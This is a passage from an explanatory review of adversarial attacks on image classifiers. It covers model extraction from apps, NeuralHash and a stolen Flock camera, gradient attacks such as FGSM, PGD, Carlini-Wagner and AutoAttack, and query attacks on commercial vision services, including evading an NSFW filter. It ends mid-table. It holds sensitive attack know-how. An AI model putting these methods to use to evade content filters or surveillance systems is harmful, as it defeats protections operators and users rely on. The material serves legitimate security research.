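Such a network has about 14,000 parameters if it takes full 28-by-28 images, while ResNet-50, a standard image network, has about 25 million. Ito and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any numbers as input, and that the model computes with high precision. An image endpoint usually accepts only ordinary image files, whose pixel values are limited to 256 levels, which makes a bend much harder to locate exactly.

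Liu and colleagues removed one of these assumptions for convolutional networks, in which each neuron takes input from a small patch of the image. The weights an attacker recovers for such a neuron are zero outside its patch, so the attacker can infer the layer's design from the size and spacing of the patches. Their method recovered the architecture of every network they tested with only a few additional queries, and it works with scores or with labels alone.

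These networks came from earlier extraction research and are also small by commercial standards. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) includes experiments on LeNet-5, a digit-reading design from the 1990s, and estimates some of the running times partly from counts obtained with white-box access.

Exact extraction of a large commercial classifier through its endpoint therefore still looks infeasible, but an attacker rarely needs an exact copy. Suya and colleagues point out that a copy is useful for making adversarial examples if it shares the target's weaknesses, which should be easier to achieve than agreement on every input. Even learning the target's model family can help, because the attacker can then prepare examples on a public model from the same family.

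Approximate copies can be expensive too. One method that Suya and colleagues cite needs at least 4 million queries to copy a model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. At $1 per thousand queries, that would cost at least $4,000, and the provider would have plenty of time to notice. But the attacker pays only once and can then use the copy for any number of attacks.

### Models inside apps and browsers

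Companies run classifiers on users' devices because the results arrive faster and private data can stay on the device. The model must then be stored there too. Encryption can protect the stored file, but unless special hardware shields the computation, the device has to decrypt the model to run it.

*Mind Your Weights* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) measured how well app developers protect their models. Among 46,753 popular Android apps, the researchers found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. In 41% of these, the model had no protection, and anyone could copy it from the app's installation package. The researchers also extracted models from 66% of the apps that did protect or encrypt them, using fairly simple tools that watch an app while it runs.

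With some ad blockers, the attacker is certain to have the model. Ordinary ad blockers check web addresses and page elements against lists, but publishers can change those addresses and elements. A perceptual ad blocker instead processes the page as an image and classifies parts of it as advertisements. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) studies this approach. The blocker runs in the user's browser, so publishers and advertising networks can install it and study the model for as long as they like.

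Publishers control the ad blocker's input, since they design the pages and the advertisements. A publisher can spend days preparing a perturbation that the blocker has to classify in a fraction of a second. For each of seven ad detectors, the researchers altered advertisements, logos or page content in ways that misled the detector every time. In one demonstration, a social network user posted an altered picture that made the ad blocker remove another user's ordinary post.

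An update would help the blocker only briefly, because the publisher receives the new model at the same time as everyone else and can repeat the attack on it.

### NeuralHash

Apple's NeuralHash is the best-known case of a model that outsiders extracted from a consumer product. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos being uploaded to iCloud against known images of child sexual abuse. NeuralHash is a neural network that converts a picture into a 96-bit fingerprint designed to stay the same after resizing or compression. The system would compare this fingerprint with those of the known images, in effect classifying each picture as "match" or "no match".

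To hide the list, Apple planned to store it on the phone only in encrypted form. The phone would not be able to determine whether a picture matched, and Apple would learn of matches only after an account had about 30. But the network that computed the fingerprints had to run on the phone, and a version of it was already in Apple's operating systems. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar had published a way to export it. Other people soon produced pairs of unrelated pictures with the same fingerprint.

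Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) then studied the exported network in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. With access to its gradients, they could alter a picture slightly to change its fingerprint or give it another picture's fingerprint.

Apple replied that the exported version was not the final one, and that a second, secret fingerprinting system on its servers would check any matches before a person reviewed them. This was a reasonable defense against false matches, because an attacker who wanted to incriminate someone would have to fool both systems while seeing only one. But it would not catch someone hiding a forbidden picture, because if the phone's network produced the wrong fingerprint, the server would have no match to check. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

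### The copied Flock camera

Unlike a phone, a roadside camera doesn't belong to the public, but it hangs unattended, so a model stored on it can still be stolen. In September 2026 a group of hackers calling itself stegan0gram took down a Flock Safety camera and copied almost all of its storage, without breaching Flock's cloud network. 404 Media and WIRED analysed the files together, Cox (2026) reported in *Hackers Stole Flock’s Camera Software*.

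Flock had said that on-device encryption protected its cameras. Constantin (2026) reports in *Why just destroy them* that hackers got into the camera's Android system and found several parts of the storage unencrypted. One of these parts, labelled "media", contained a key to another section, which held much of the recorded video and many still images. The device ran about 20 apps built by Flock. Much of the most sensitive storage remained encrypted, and the hackers could not read it.

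TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) reports that the accessible footage included 27,321 clips, each one or two seconds long. Some headlines implied that the hackers had obtained 1.6 million pictures, but that figure is the number of images the camera had generated of some 50,200 passing vehicles, according to logs covering about 21 days.

The recognition work was split between the camera and Flock's servers:

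| Step | Where it ran |
|---|---|
| Detecting vehicles, people, bicycles and licence plates | On the camera |
| Selecting and cropping useful frames for upload | On the camera |
| Reading the characters on the plate | Apparently on the servers |
| Identifying the vehicle's colour, make and model | Apparently on the servers |

Cox and TechSpot both describe the server steps tentatively, because the investigators had the camera but not the servers. The analysis found no evidence of active facial recognition, but the plate detector sometimes mistook other graphics for plates, including an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag.

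The copy therefore helps an attacker with some steps but not others. If the hackers can run the detection software on their own computers, they can test as many pictures as they like and see each result, which no driver can do at the roadside. If they can also read the detection model's parameters, they have white-box access to that step. The model that reads the characters remains a black box that they cannot query.

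As with NeuralHash, a secret step on the server protects better against some goals than others. An attacker who wants the system to read a false number still has to fool the server, but one who wants to go unrecorded may only need to defeat the detector on the camera, because the server can't read a plate in a frame it never receives. This would still be difficult in practice, since the camera took about 28 images of a typical vehicle and more than 100 of some, and a single good frame may be enough to read the plate.

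On Suya and colleagues' grid, an attacker with tens of thousands of clips from the target's own camera has much higher-quality data than one with photographs from the web, because the clips show the real viewing angles, lighting and blur. The attacker probably also has enough clips to help train a stand-in model.

Flock had some warning in 2025, when the security researcher Jon Gaines took apart one of its plate readers and documented flaws that could give an attacker full control of it. According to Constantin, the company acknowledged the findings but replied that an attacker would need to have the camera in hand, and that cameras kept pictures only briefly after sending them. The recovered footage seems to contradict the second point. After the 2026 theft, Flock said that removing its cameras was illegal, that nobody had reported the problem through its disclosure process and that it lacked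 the detail to assess the claims.

The need for physical access does little to protect a company with so many cameras in public places. A thief needs only one camera to study the software that similar ones run, and stegan0gram says it is publishing its method so that other people can do the same.

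## White-box attacks: following the model's gradient

Someone who has copied a model from an app or a stolen camera can use its gradient to find adversarial examples.

### The gradient with respect to the input

A classifier's loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. L(θ, x, y) denotes the loss of a model with parameters θ on an input x whose true label is y. The gradient of the loss is a list of the rates at which the loss rises as each variable increases.

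Engineers train a model on fixed inputs by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, ∇θL, and moving the parameters against it to lower the loss. An attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and moves the input along the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, to raise the loss. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in training, can compute both.

For example, a logistic regression might compute the score z = 2x₁ − x₂ and return "stop sign" when z is positive. For a real stop sign with inputs (0.6, 0.7), the score is 0.5 and the model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.62.

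| Variables | Current values | Gradient of the loss | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (2, −1) | (−0.23, −0.26) | The engineer, who raises both weights |
| Inputs | (0.6, 0.7) | (−0.76, 0.38) | The attacker, who lowers x₁ and raises x₂ |

### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and defined the perturbation as

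δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every input value moves up or down by exactly ε. In the example above, ε = 0.2 changes the inputs to (0.4, 0.9). The score becomes −0.1, so the classifier no longer returns "stop sign".

FGSM ignores how steep each slope is because an ℓ∞ budget limits every value separately, so moving one pixel less does not let the attacker move another more. If the loss were linear in the input, no other perturbation within the budget would raise it more than FGSM's does. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and steps in the direction that lowers it.

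FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for a logistic regression model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

### Ten thousand small changes

Suppose a linear classifier takes 10,000 input values, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. It gives a particular input a score of 1, and the label changes if the score falls below 0. The attacker may change each input value by ε = 0.02.

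One change moves the score by only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. If the attacker gives every change the opposite sign to its weight, all 10,000 changes together lower the score by 2.0, from its clean value of 1 to −1.

With random signs, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The net change is typically about 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, which leaves the score close to 1. Random signs would have to produce a net change 50 times larger than this to reach the boundary.

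The gap grows with the number of inputs, if the weights keep the same size:

| Inputs | Aligned changes move the score by | Random changes typically move it by |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 150,528 (a 224 by 224 colour picture) | 30 | 0.08 |

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks fail for the same reason, an idea now known as the linearity hypothesis. They argued that the networks are too linear because engineers prefer components such as ReLU neurons, which behave almost linearly and are therefore easy to train. Researchers had previously suspected that the networks were too irregular.

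The hypothesis explains why random noise does so little harm and why training on it barely helps against adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise to the training images of a digit-reading network, the network still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples, about as many as when it was trained without the noise.

### Projected gradient descent

A deep network is not a straight-line function, so the slopes at the original image may be wrong a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes the slopes again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test of robustness. Each step is

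xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the result to the permitted region. For an ℓ∞ budget, projection means clipping. If a pixel starts at 0.50 and ε is 0.03, the attack may set it anywhere from 0.47 to 0.53. With α = 0.01, three upward steps bring it to 0.53. A fourth would give 0.54, which the projection cuts back to 0.53. FGSM is PGD with a single step of size ε.

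PGD can stop at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at nearby points but not the highest possible within the budget. Attackers therefore run it several times from random points within the budget and keep the best result. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, but with very similar losses.

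Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. The conjecture held up fairly well for the network they had trained on PGD examples to classify small colour images. Later, stronger tests lowered that network's accuracy under attack only from 47% to 44%. The conjecture failed badly for some other networks, whose gradients were misleading.

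### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner, like Szegedy and colleagues before them, looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label t. Their ℓ2 attack minimizes

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ).

The first term keeps the change small. The second penalises the attack until it succeeds:

f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ),

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for label i. Suppose the logits are 5 for "stop", 2 for the target "speed limit" and 1 for "yield". The target trails by 3, so f = 3. With κ = 0, f reaches zero when the target draws level, and from then on the attack only tries to shrink δ. With κ = 5, it keeps pushing until the target leads by 5, which gives a more confident error but needs a larger change.

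The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the attack leaves the image almost unchanged and fails. If it is too large, the first steps move too quickly towards the wrong label, and the final δ is larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found a good value in 20 rounds of binary search, with up to 10,000 steps in each round.

Carlini and Wagner kept every pixel value between 0 and 1 by writing it as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies in that range for any w, and searching over w instead. Because image files store brightness as whole numbers, they then rounded the result to the nearest allowed levels. If rounding weakened the attack, they restored it by adjusting single pixels.

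The choice of f mattered more than these details. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions on 1,000 attacks, and the best produced perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst. Cross-entropy, which earlier researchers had mostly used, did poorly because its slope was about a million times smaller at the original image than at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suited both points.

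Carlini and Wagner's attack defeated defensive distillation, a training method that had reduced the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It succeeded on every image they tried. In an extreme case against Inception v3, a large image network, they changed the label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel.

| Attack | What it optimizes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Highest loss within ε, treating the loss as linear | One gradient |
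| PGD | Highest loss within ε | Usually tens to hundreds of gradients per start |
| Carlini-Wagner | Smallest change that gives the target label | Up to 200,000 gradients at the settings above |

### How well the linearity hypothesis has held up

Carlini and Wagner found some support for the hypothesis. They moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version, and the target label's logit rose almost linearly along the way, with a correlation above 0.9.

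*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the hypothesis more directly. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions and is exactly linear within each one. The paper found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the FGSM direction crosses more boundaries than a random direction does. It concluded that this falsifies the hypothesis, which goes too far, because a path can cross many boundaries while the network's slope changes only slightly at each.

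The size of the bending matters, and Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured it in *How Local Is Local Enough?* They studied encoders, the parts of image models that convert a picture into features, and recorded how far they could move a picture before its features differed from the linear prediction by more than 10%. In random directions, the median distance was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels per pixel, depending on the encoder. For comparison, rounding a picture to whole brightness levels causes an error of about 0.29 grey levels per pixel. In the most sensitive direction, the prediction failed at an even shorter distance.

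Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested DeepFool, an attack that treats the classifier as linear and jumps to the nearest boundary. The first jump would always change the label if the classifier were linear, but it did so for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, depending on the network. The typical jump still achieved 66% to 94% of the predicted change in the scores. Steps along the sign of a gradient, like those FGSM takes, moved the output in the predicted direction for nearly every image, but typically only 31% to 64% as far as predicted.

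The gradient is a good guide to which way to change an input but a poor guide to how far, so attacks that recompute it after each step do better than FGSM, which computes it only once. Many small changes aligned with the gradient can still add up to a large effect, but these results contradict the stronger claim that networks are nearly linear across a typical perturbation budget.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in the features networks learn. A network can store more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the overlaps do little harm. An attacker can activate many features slightly, and their effects on a single target feature add up, just as the effects of small pixel changes do in the linear example. If 100 features each overlap with the target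 by 0.1 and the attacker activates each by 0.1, the target receives 1.0.

In small models that represented 100 features with 20 neurons, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap between features generally made the model easier to attack, and that training on adversarial examples reduced the overlap. They could test only the second effect in a real image network, and only indirectly. Their paper, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), concludes that overlap is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

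*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. It examines the set of all inputs that a network classifies with high confidence as, say, "cat". Images in the CIFAR-10 dataset are small colour images with 3,072 values each. For a standard network, the "cat" set extends in about 3,060 independent directions, while photographs of real cats vary in only about 20. Most images in the set look like noise, but because the set extends in nearly every direction, every picture of a dog is close to one of them.

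Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets resisted attack better. This is a correlation, and whatever makes a network robust may shrink the sets as a side effect. The account describes how much of the input space the wrong labels occupy, while the linearity hypothesis describes how an attacker can reach them in one step, so both could be right. Gorton and Lewis say that researchers still have no agreed explanation.

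### One perturbation for many inputs

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack start from a particular input, so the attacker must have the exact file in advance. An attacker trying to disrupt a live video stream does not know what the next frame will contain and may not have time to run hundreds of steps on it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single perturbation v can work for most images. They required its size to stay within the budget and the label to change for at least a chosen share of images:

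‖v‖ ≤ ε and Pr[f(x + v) ≠ f(x)] ≥ 1 − r,

where r is the share of failures the attacker will accept. The search begins with v = 0 and goes through a set of sample images. If x + v still has its original label, the attacker uses DeepFool to find a small extra change that pushes this image over the boundary, adds it to v and projects v back into the budget. Several passes through the samples may be necessary.

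Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a single perturbation v from 10,000 images and tested it on 50,000 others. Changing each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels out of 255, v changed the label of 78% to 94% of the new images, depending on the network. When computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, v still changed more than 30% of the labels on one network.

During the attack, the attacker only has to add v to each image, with no gradient and no further access to the model. However, the perturbation is larger than the single brightness level that changed GoogLeNet's prediction, and the attacker has less control over the result. Universal perturbations tended to push images towards a few dominant labels, which the attacker had not chosen.

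This makes stolen models more dangerous, because the attacker can do the computation long before anyone sees the final input. But they must still be able to edit the image file, which a driver passing a camera cannot do.

### Where gradients fail

A gradient attack needs gradients that point towards inputs the model will misclassify. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several ways a model can lack such gradients, often because of a defence.

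Preprocessing is a common reason that a system has no useful gradient. Suppose a system rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before classifying the picture. Pixels at 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5. A small change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the slope is zero. At 0.55 the rounded value jumps, so the slope is undefined. JPEG compression also includes a rounding step.

The usual remedy is to replace the awkward step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Rounding changes a pixel very little, so the attacker treats it as if it did nothing. Writing g for the preprocessing step and f for the classifier's output score, the approximation is

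∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

The attacker runs the real system forwards, including the rounding, and leaves the rounding out only when working backwards to compute the slopes. If the slope at 0.5 points downwards, the attack lowers the pixel from 0.52 in small steps. The output doesn't change until the pixel passes 0.45, when the system rounds it to 0.4 instead of 0.5. The slopes are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both directions worked far less well or not at all, because the attack then optimizes against the approximation instead of the real system.

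If a system randomly resizes or shifts each picture, a change based on the gradient from one run may not work on the next. The attacker can instead follow the average gradient over many random runs, which points towards changes that work for most of them. Attacks on physical objects use the same technique to cope with different viewing angles.

The third cause is saturated outputs. When a classifier is extremely confident, the softmax and cross-entropy functions are almost flat. If the correct label's logit is 120 higher than any other, the other labels have probabilities of about 10⁻⁵², which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD stays where it started. Dividing all the logits by 100 restores the gradient without changing any predicted label. The attack can also use a loss computed directly from the logits, as Carlini and Wagner did.

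Some signs of a failing gradient are easy to check. An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, since it can replace the whole picture. An attack that takes many steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step, and random guessing should not find errors that a gradient attack misses. An attacker can also estimate gradients from the model's outputs instead of computing them exactly, as many black-box attacks do. Text needs other methods because words cannot be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can.

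### AutoAttack

The outcome of a white-box test depends on the tester's skill. Someone who chooses a bad step size or a saturated loss can report a fragile model as robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that needs no tuning.

| Attack | How it searches | Uses gradients? |
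|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD with an automatic step size | Yes |
| APGD with a logit-ratio loss | The same, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn | Yes |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces each of nine wrong labels | Yes |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries | No |

APGD starts with large steps of size 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

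The logit-ratio loss avoids saturation. For an image that the model still labels correctly, its untargeted form is minus the gap between the largest and second-largest logits, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest. Logits of 10, 6 and 2 give −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 makes the softmax output far more extreme but leaves this loss at −0.5.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail, and the share of such images is the model's robust accuracy. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models that had no random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. One digit-reading model had a robust accuracy of zero, compared with a reported 64%.

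Combining the attacks matters because a single attack can fail completely. On one model with 81% accuracy on clean images, APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 80%, while the full set reduced it to 40%. On another model, FAB found no errors, and the random search, which uses no gradients, did better than the three gradient-based attacks.

AutoAttack is still the standard tool. RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses it, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Croce and Hein presented it as a minimum test. It does not adapt to an unusual preprocessing step, for example, so if that step blocks gradients, only AutoAttack's random search may still work properly. A determined attacker would write a smooth approximation of the step.

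*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. AutoAttack also tests only one value of ε at a time. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) instead combines attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation for each test image. An operator can use those sizes to calculate robust accuracy at any ε.

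## Black-box attacks that query the target

A customer of a paid image classification endpoint can alter a picture slightly, submit it and see how the answer changes, even though they cannot compute the model's gradient. A query attack repeats this until the model gives a wrong answer. The number of queries needed depends heavily on whether the endpoint returns scores or only a label.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

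An attacker who sees scores can measure the slope for one pixel value with finite differences. The attacker raises the value by a small amount h and queries the model, then lowers it by h from its original level and queries again. Write F(x) for the score of the correct label, and eᵢ for a change of 1 in value i alone. The central difference is

∂F/∂xᵢ ≈ (F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h.

Suppose the "stop sign" score is 0.617 after the attacker raises a pixel by 0.01 and 0.623 after lowering it by 0.01. The slope is −0.006 / 0.02 = −0.3, so the attacker should raise the pixel to lower the score. According to Suya and colleagues, ZOO (2017), short for "zeroth order optimization", was the first attack on neural networks to estimate gradients this way.

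Estimating a full gradient through queries is slow and expensive. It takes two queries for each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour picture, or 301,056 in total. At an assumed price of $1 per thousand queries, that costs about $301, and at ten queries a second it takes more than eight hours. An attack like PGD needs a new gradient at each step, so 20 steps would cost about $6,000 for a single picture. ZOO used fewer queries by estimating the slopes for only some of the values at each step.

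The slope is also harder to measure on real endpoints, because an ordinary image file can't record a change smaller than 1/255 and many services round their scores. If the endpoint in the example returned two decimal places, both scores would be 0.62 and the measured slope would be zero. Changing many pixels together produces a larger difference in the score, which is easier to detect.

### Random directions and random search

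Ilyas and colleagues (2018) estimated the gradient by changing every pixel at once. The attacker adds a random pattern u to the picture and queries the model, then subtracts the same pattern from the original and queries again. The two scores give the slope along u. After n such pairs, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/n) Σᵢ [(F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)) / 2σ] · uᵢ,

where σ sets the size of the test changes. Patterns that raise the score count positively and patterns that lower it count negatively, in proportion to how much they move it.

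An estimate from 50 pairs takes 100 queries and is very rough. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which would be 1 for a perfect match, is about √(n/d), where n is the number of pairs and d is the number of input values. Here that is √(50/150,528), or about 0.018. A step along the estimate therefore changes the score only about 2% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient.

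Computing the exact gradient takes about 3,010 times as many queries as making the rough estimate. The rough estimate makes about 55 times as much progress per query, as long as the score stays roughly linear. The errors in successive estimates point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, while the small correct part of each estimate adds up.

An attack does not need a very accurate gradient. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, cite earlier experiments that considered only whether each pixel value should go up or down. Getting this direction right for the 20% to 30% of values with the steepest gradients fooled image networks more than 70% of the time.

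Random search doesn't use a gradient, so the attacker needs no queries to estimate one before changing the image. In SimBA (2019), the attacker picks one pixel value at random and raises it by a fixed step. If the score of the correct label falls, the attacker keeps the change. Otherwise, the attacker tries lowering the value. Each attempt takes at most two queries. A variant, SimBA-DCT, adds wave-like patterns that spread across the picture.

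The Square Attack (2020) changes every pixel in a randomly placed square, usually by the full budget ε, and keeps the change if it helps. The squares start large and shrink as the attack goes on. A square that covers 10% of a 224 by 224 image changes about 5,000 pixels with one query. Suya and colleagues found that random search tends to work better when the attacker has a fixed budget, especially in the ℓ∞ norm, while gradient estimates are better for finding the smallest perturbation.

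Panebianco and colleagues' ECLIPSE attack combines both approaches. It measures the slopes for a sample of pixels, blurs the results to guess the slopes of neighbouring pixels, and keeps the altered picture only if the target label's score has risen. It needed a median of 8,125 queries to make a research network label a cat as a dog, or 12,870 without the blur. Even the larger number is under 5% of the queries needed to measure one full gradient for a 224 by 224 picture.

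### When the target returns only a label

In a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label. This makes the model's gradient hard to estimate, because a small change to an image usually leaves the label the same. A small change alters the label only at the decision boundary between two labels. Hard-label attacks therefore start from an image that the model labels differently from the original and move it towards the original.

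The Boundary Attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) was the first of this kind. It starts from a picture that the model already labels differently from the original, such as a photograph of something else. At each step, the attacker changes the picture slightly in a random direction, then moves it slightly towards the original, and keeps the result if the model still gets it wrong. The picture gradually comes to look like the original. The attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably.

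HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2020) replaces the random walk with an estimated direction:

1. The attacker bisects the line between the misclassified picture and the original, each time keeping the half that contains the change of label. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length.
2. From the boundary, the attacker tries many small random steps uᵢ. Each gets a vote φᵢ of +1 if the model gives a wrong label and −1 if it gives the right one. The average of φᵢ·uᵢ points roughly straight into the wrong region.
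3. The attacker moves in that direction, shortening the step if the model returns to the correct label.
4. The attacker bisects towards the original again, which usually gives a closer boundary point, and repeats the process.

For example, a model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, as input and gives the wrong label wherever x₁ + 2x₂ is at least 2. The original input is (0, 0), and the closest misclassified input is (0.4, 0.8), at a distance of 0.89. The attacker starts from a misclassified input at (4, 0) and bisects the line between it and the original, which locates the boundary at (2, 0).

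Small test steps upwards in either input give the wrong label and small steps downwards give the right one, so the votes average to the direction (1, 1). The attacker moves to (3, 1) and bisects towards the original, which gives (1.2, 0.4). Repeating this gives:

| Round | Boundary point | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 0) | 2.00 |
| 1 | (1.2, 0.4) | 1.26 |
| 2 | (0.88, 0.56) | 1.04 |
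| 3 | (0.75, 0.62) | 0.98 |

The estimate is about 18 degrees off the best direction, (1, 2). Three rounds still bring the attacker within 10% of the smallest possible distance.

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) compared such attacks on ResNet-50. The Boundary Attack needed a median of 4,555 queries to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10 (roughly six or seven brightness levels per value), and HopSkipJump needed 1,752. HopSkipJump used 93% of its queries for the small test steps and 7% to find the boundary.

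RayS, a later attack, avoids the test steps by considering only changes that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount, so the attacker only has to choose the signs. The attacker flips the signs in one block of the picture at a time, keeps the flip if it brings the decision boundary closer, and moves on to smaller blocks. RayS needed a median of 328 queries to reach an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, compared with 3,591 for HopSkipJump.

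### Tests on commercial services

The first tests on commercial services showed that attacks were possible but gave almost no information about how often they work. Brendel and colleagues tried the Boundary Attack on models from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, and Ilyas and colleagues showed a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision in 2018. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the few hard-label attacks tried on commercial systems used only three to five samples each because of the cost of queries.

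Liu and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026 on Imagga, Google Cloud Vision, Tencent and Baidu. Their attack extends RayS with a better starting point. Earlier attacks start from random noise, an unrelated picture or the same change to every pixel. Liu and colleagues found that networks tend to be most sensitive to the kinds of detail, coarse or fine, that vary most in ordinary pictures. They therefore start from a random pattern with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the picture under attack, which they can generate without querying the target.

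On ResNet-50, this pattern typically changed the label at an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.08, compared with 0.36 for random noise. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 is therefore close to success before the search begins. The search then flips signs in groups that follow the pattern, to keep useful areas intact.

The table compares the attack with ADBA, the strongest earlier method in their tests. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries in successful attacks.

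| Service | ADBA, ε = 0.05 | Liu and colleagues, ε = 0.05 | Liu and colleagues, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83%, 105 queries | 100%, 20 queries | 100%, 16 queries |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53%, 28 queries | 100%, 19 queries | 100%, 16 queries |
| Tencent | 33%, 26 queries | 75%, 20 queries | 97%, 16 queries |
| Baidu | 65%, 26 queries | 90%, 20 queries | 99%, 16 queries |

At $1 per thousand queries, 20 queries cost two cents. The pictures were a random selection from ImageNet, a standard research collection. Liu and colleagues usually sample 200 pictures, but the results for the commercial services are whole-number percentages, which would also fit a sample of 100. Either sample would be far larger than those in the early tests.

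The gap between the new attack and ADBA probably depends on a low query limit. ADBA's successes on three of the services took so few queries that the researchers must have either stopped each attempt early or tested very few images of medium difficulty. On ResNet-50, where the limits are explicit, the new attack succeeded on 55% of images within 50 queries, compared with 22.5% for ADBA. Within 1,000 queries, the rates were 97.5% and 93.5%. The new attack's main advantage is that it needs fewer queries, which matters most when a provider monitors for long searches.

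Succeeding in these tests is also easier than causing an error that an attacker could use. The attacks were untargeted, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that targeted attacks are harder. A general labelling service has many labels, so an attack might count as a success if it made the service label a Labrador as a retriever. A content filter, by contrast, has only one boundary that matters, between what it allows and what it blocks.

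Debenedetti and colleagues came closer to that problem by testing a commercial detector of "not safe for work" (NSFW) pictures. The detector rates each picture from 1 (very unlikely to contain nudity or adult content) to 5 (very likely), and the researchers counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a block. They used 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had confidently labelled NSFW.

Ordinary RayS reached a median perturbation of 32/255, or about 0.125, after 172 blocked queries. This is four times the perturbation it reached on research models, where it needed somewhat more blocked queries. The changes were noticeable but left the content recognisable. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that the detector was harder to fool because it accepts only ordinary image files, so the attack can measure its progress only in whole steps of 1/255 and many small improvements are lost to rounding.

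The content filter therefore took far more effort to evade than the labelling services did. Part of the difference may come from better attacks since 2023, so the NSFW test gives an upper estimate of the effort needed to evade such a filter now.

### Compression, detectors and human viewers

A perturbation that fools the model may still fail in use if the platform compresses the picture, a detector catches it or a person notices it. Besides the compression and detection tests described earlier, which used 150 pictures per attack, Panebianco and colleagues surveyed 127 people about how visible the changes were. The table gives the results for each of the four attacks, all of which use scores:

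| Attack | Effect survived JPEG compression | Caught by the detector | Rated "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|
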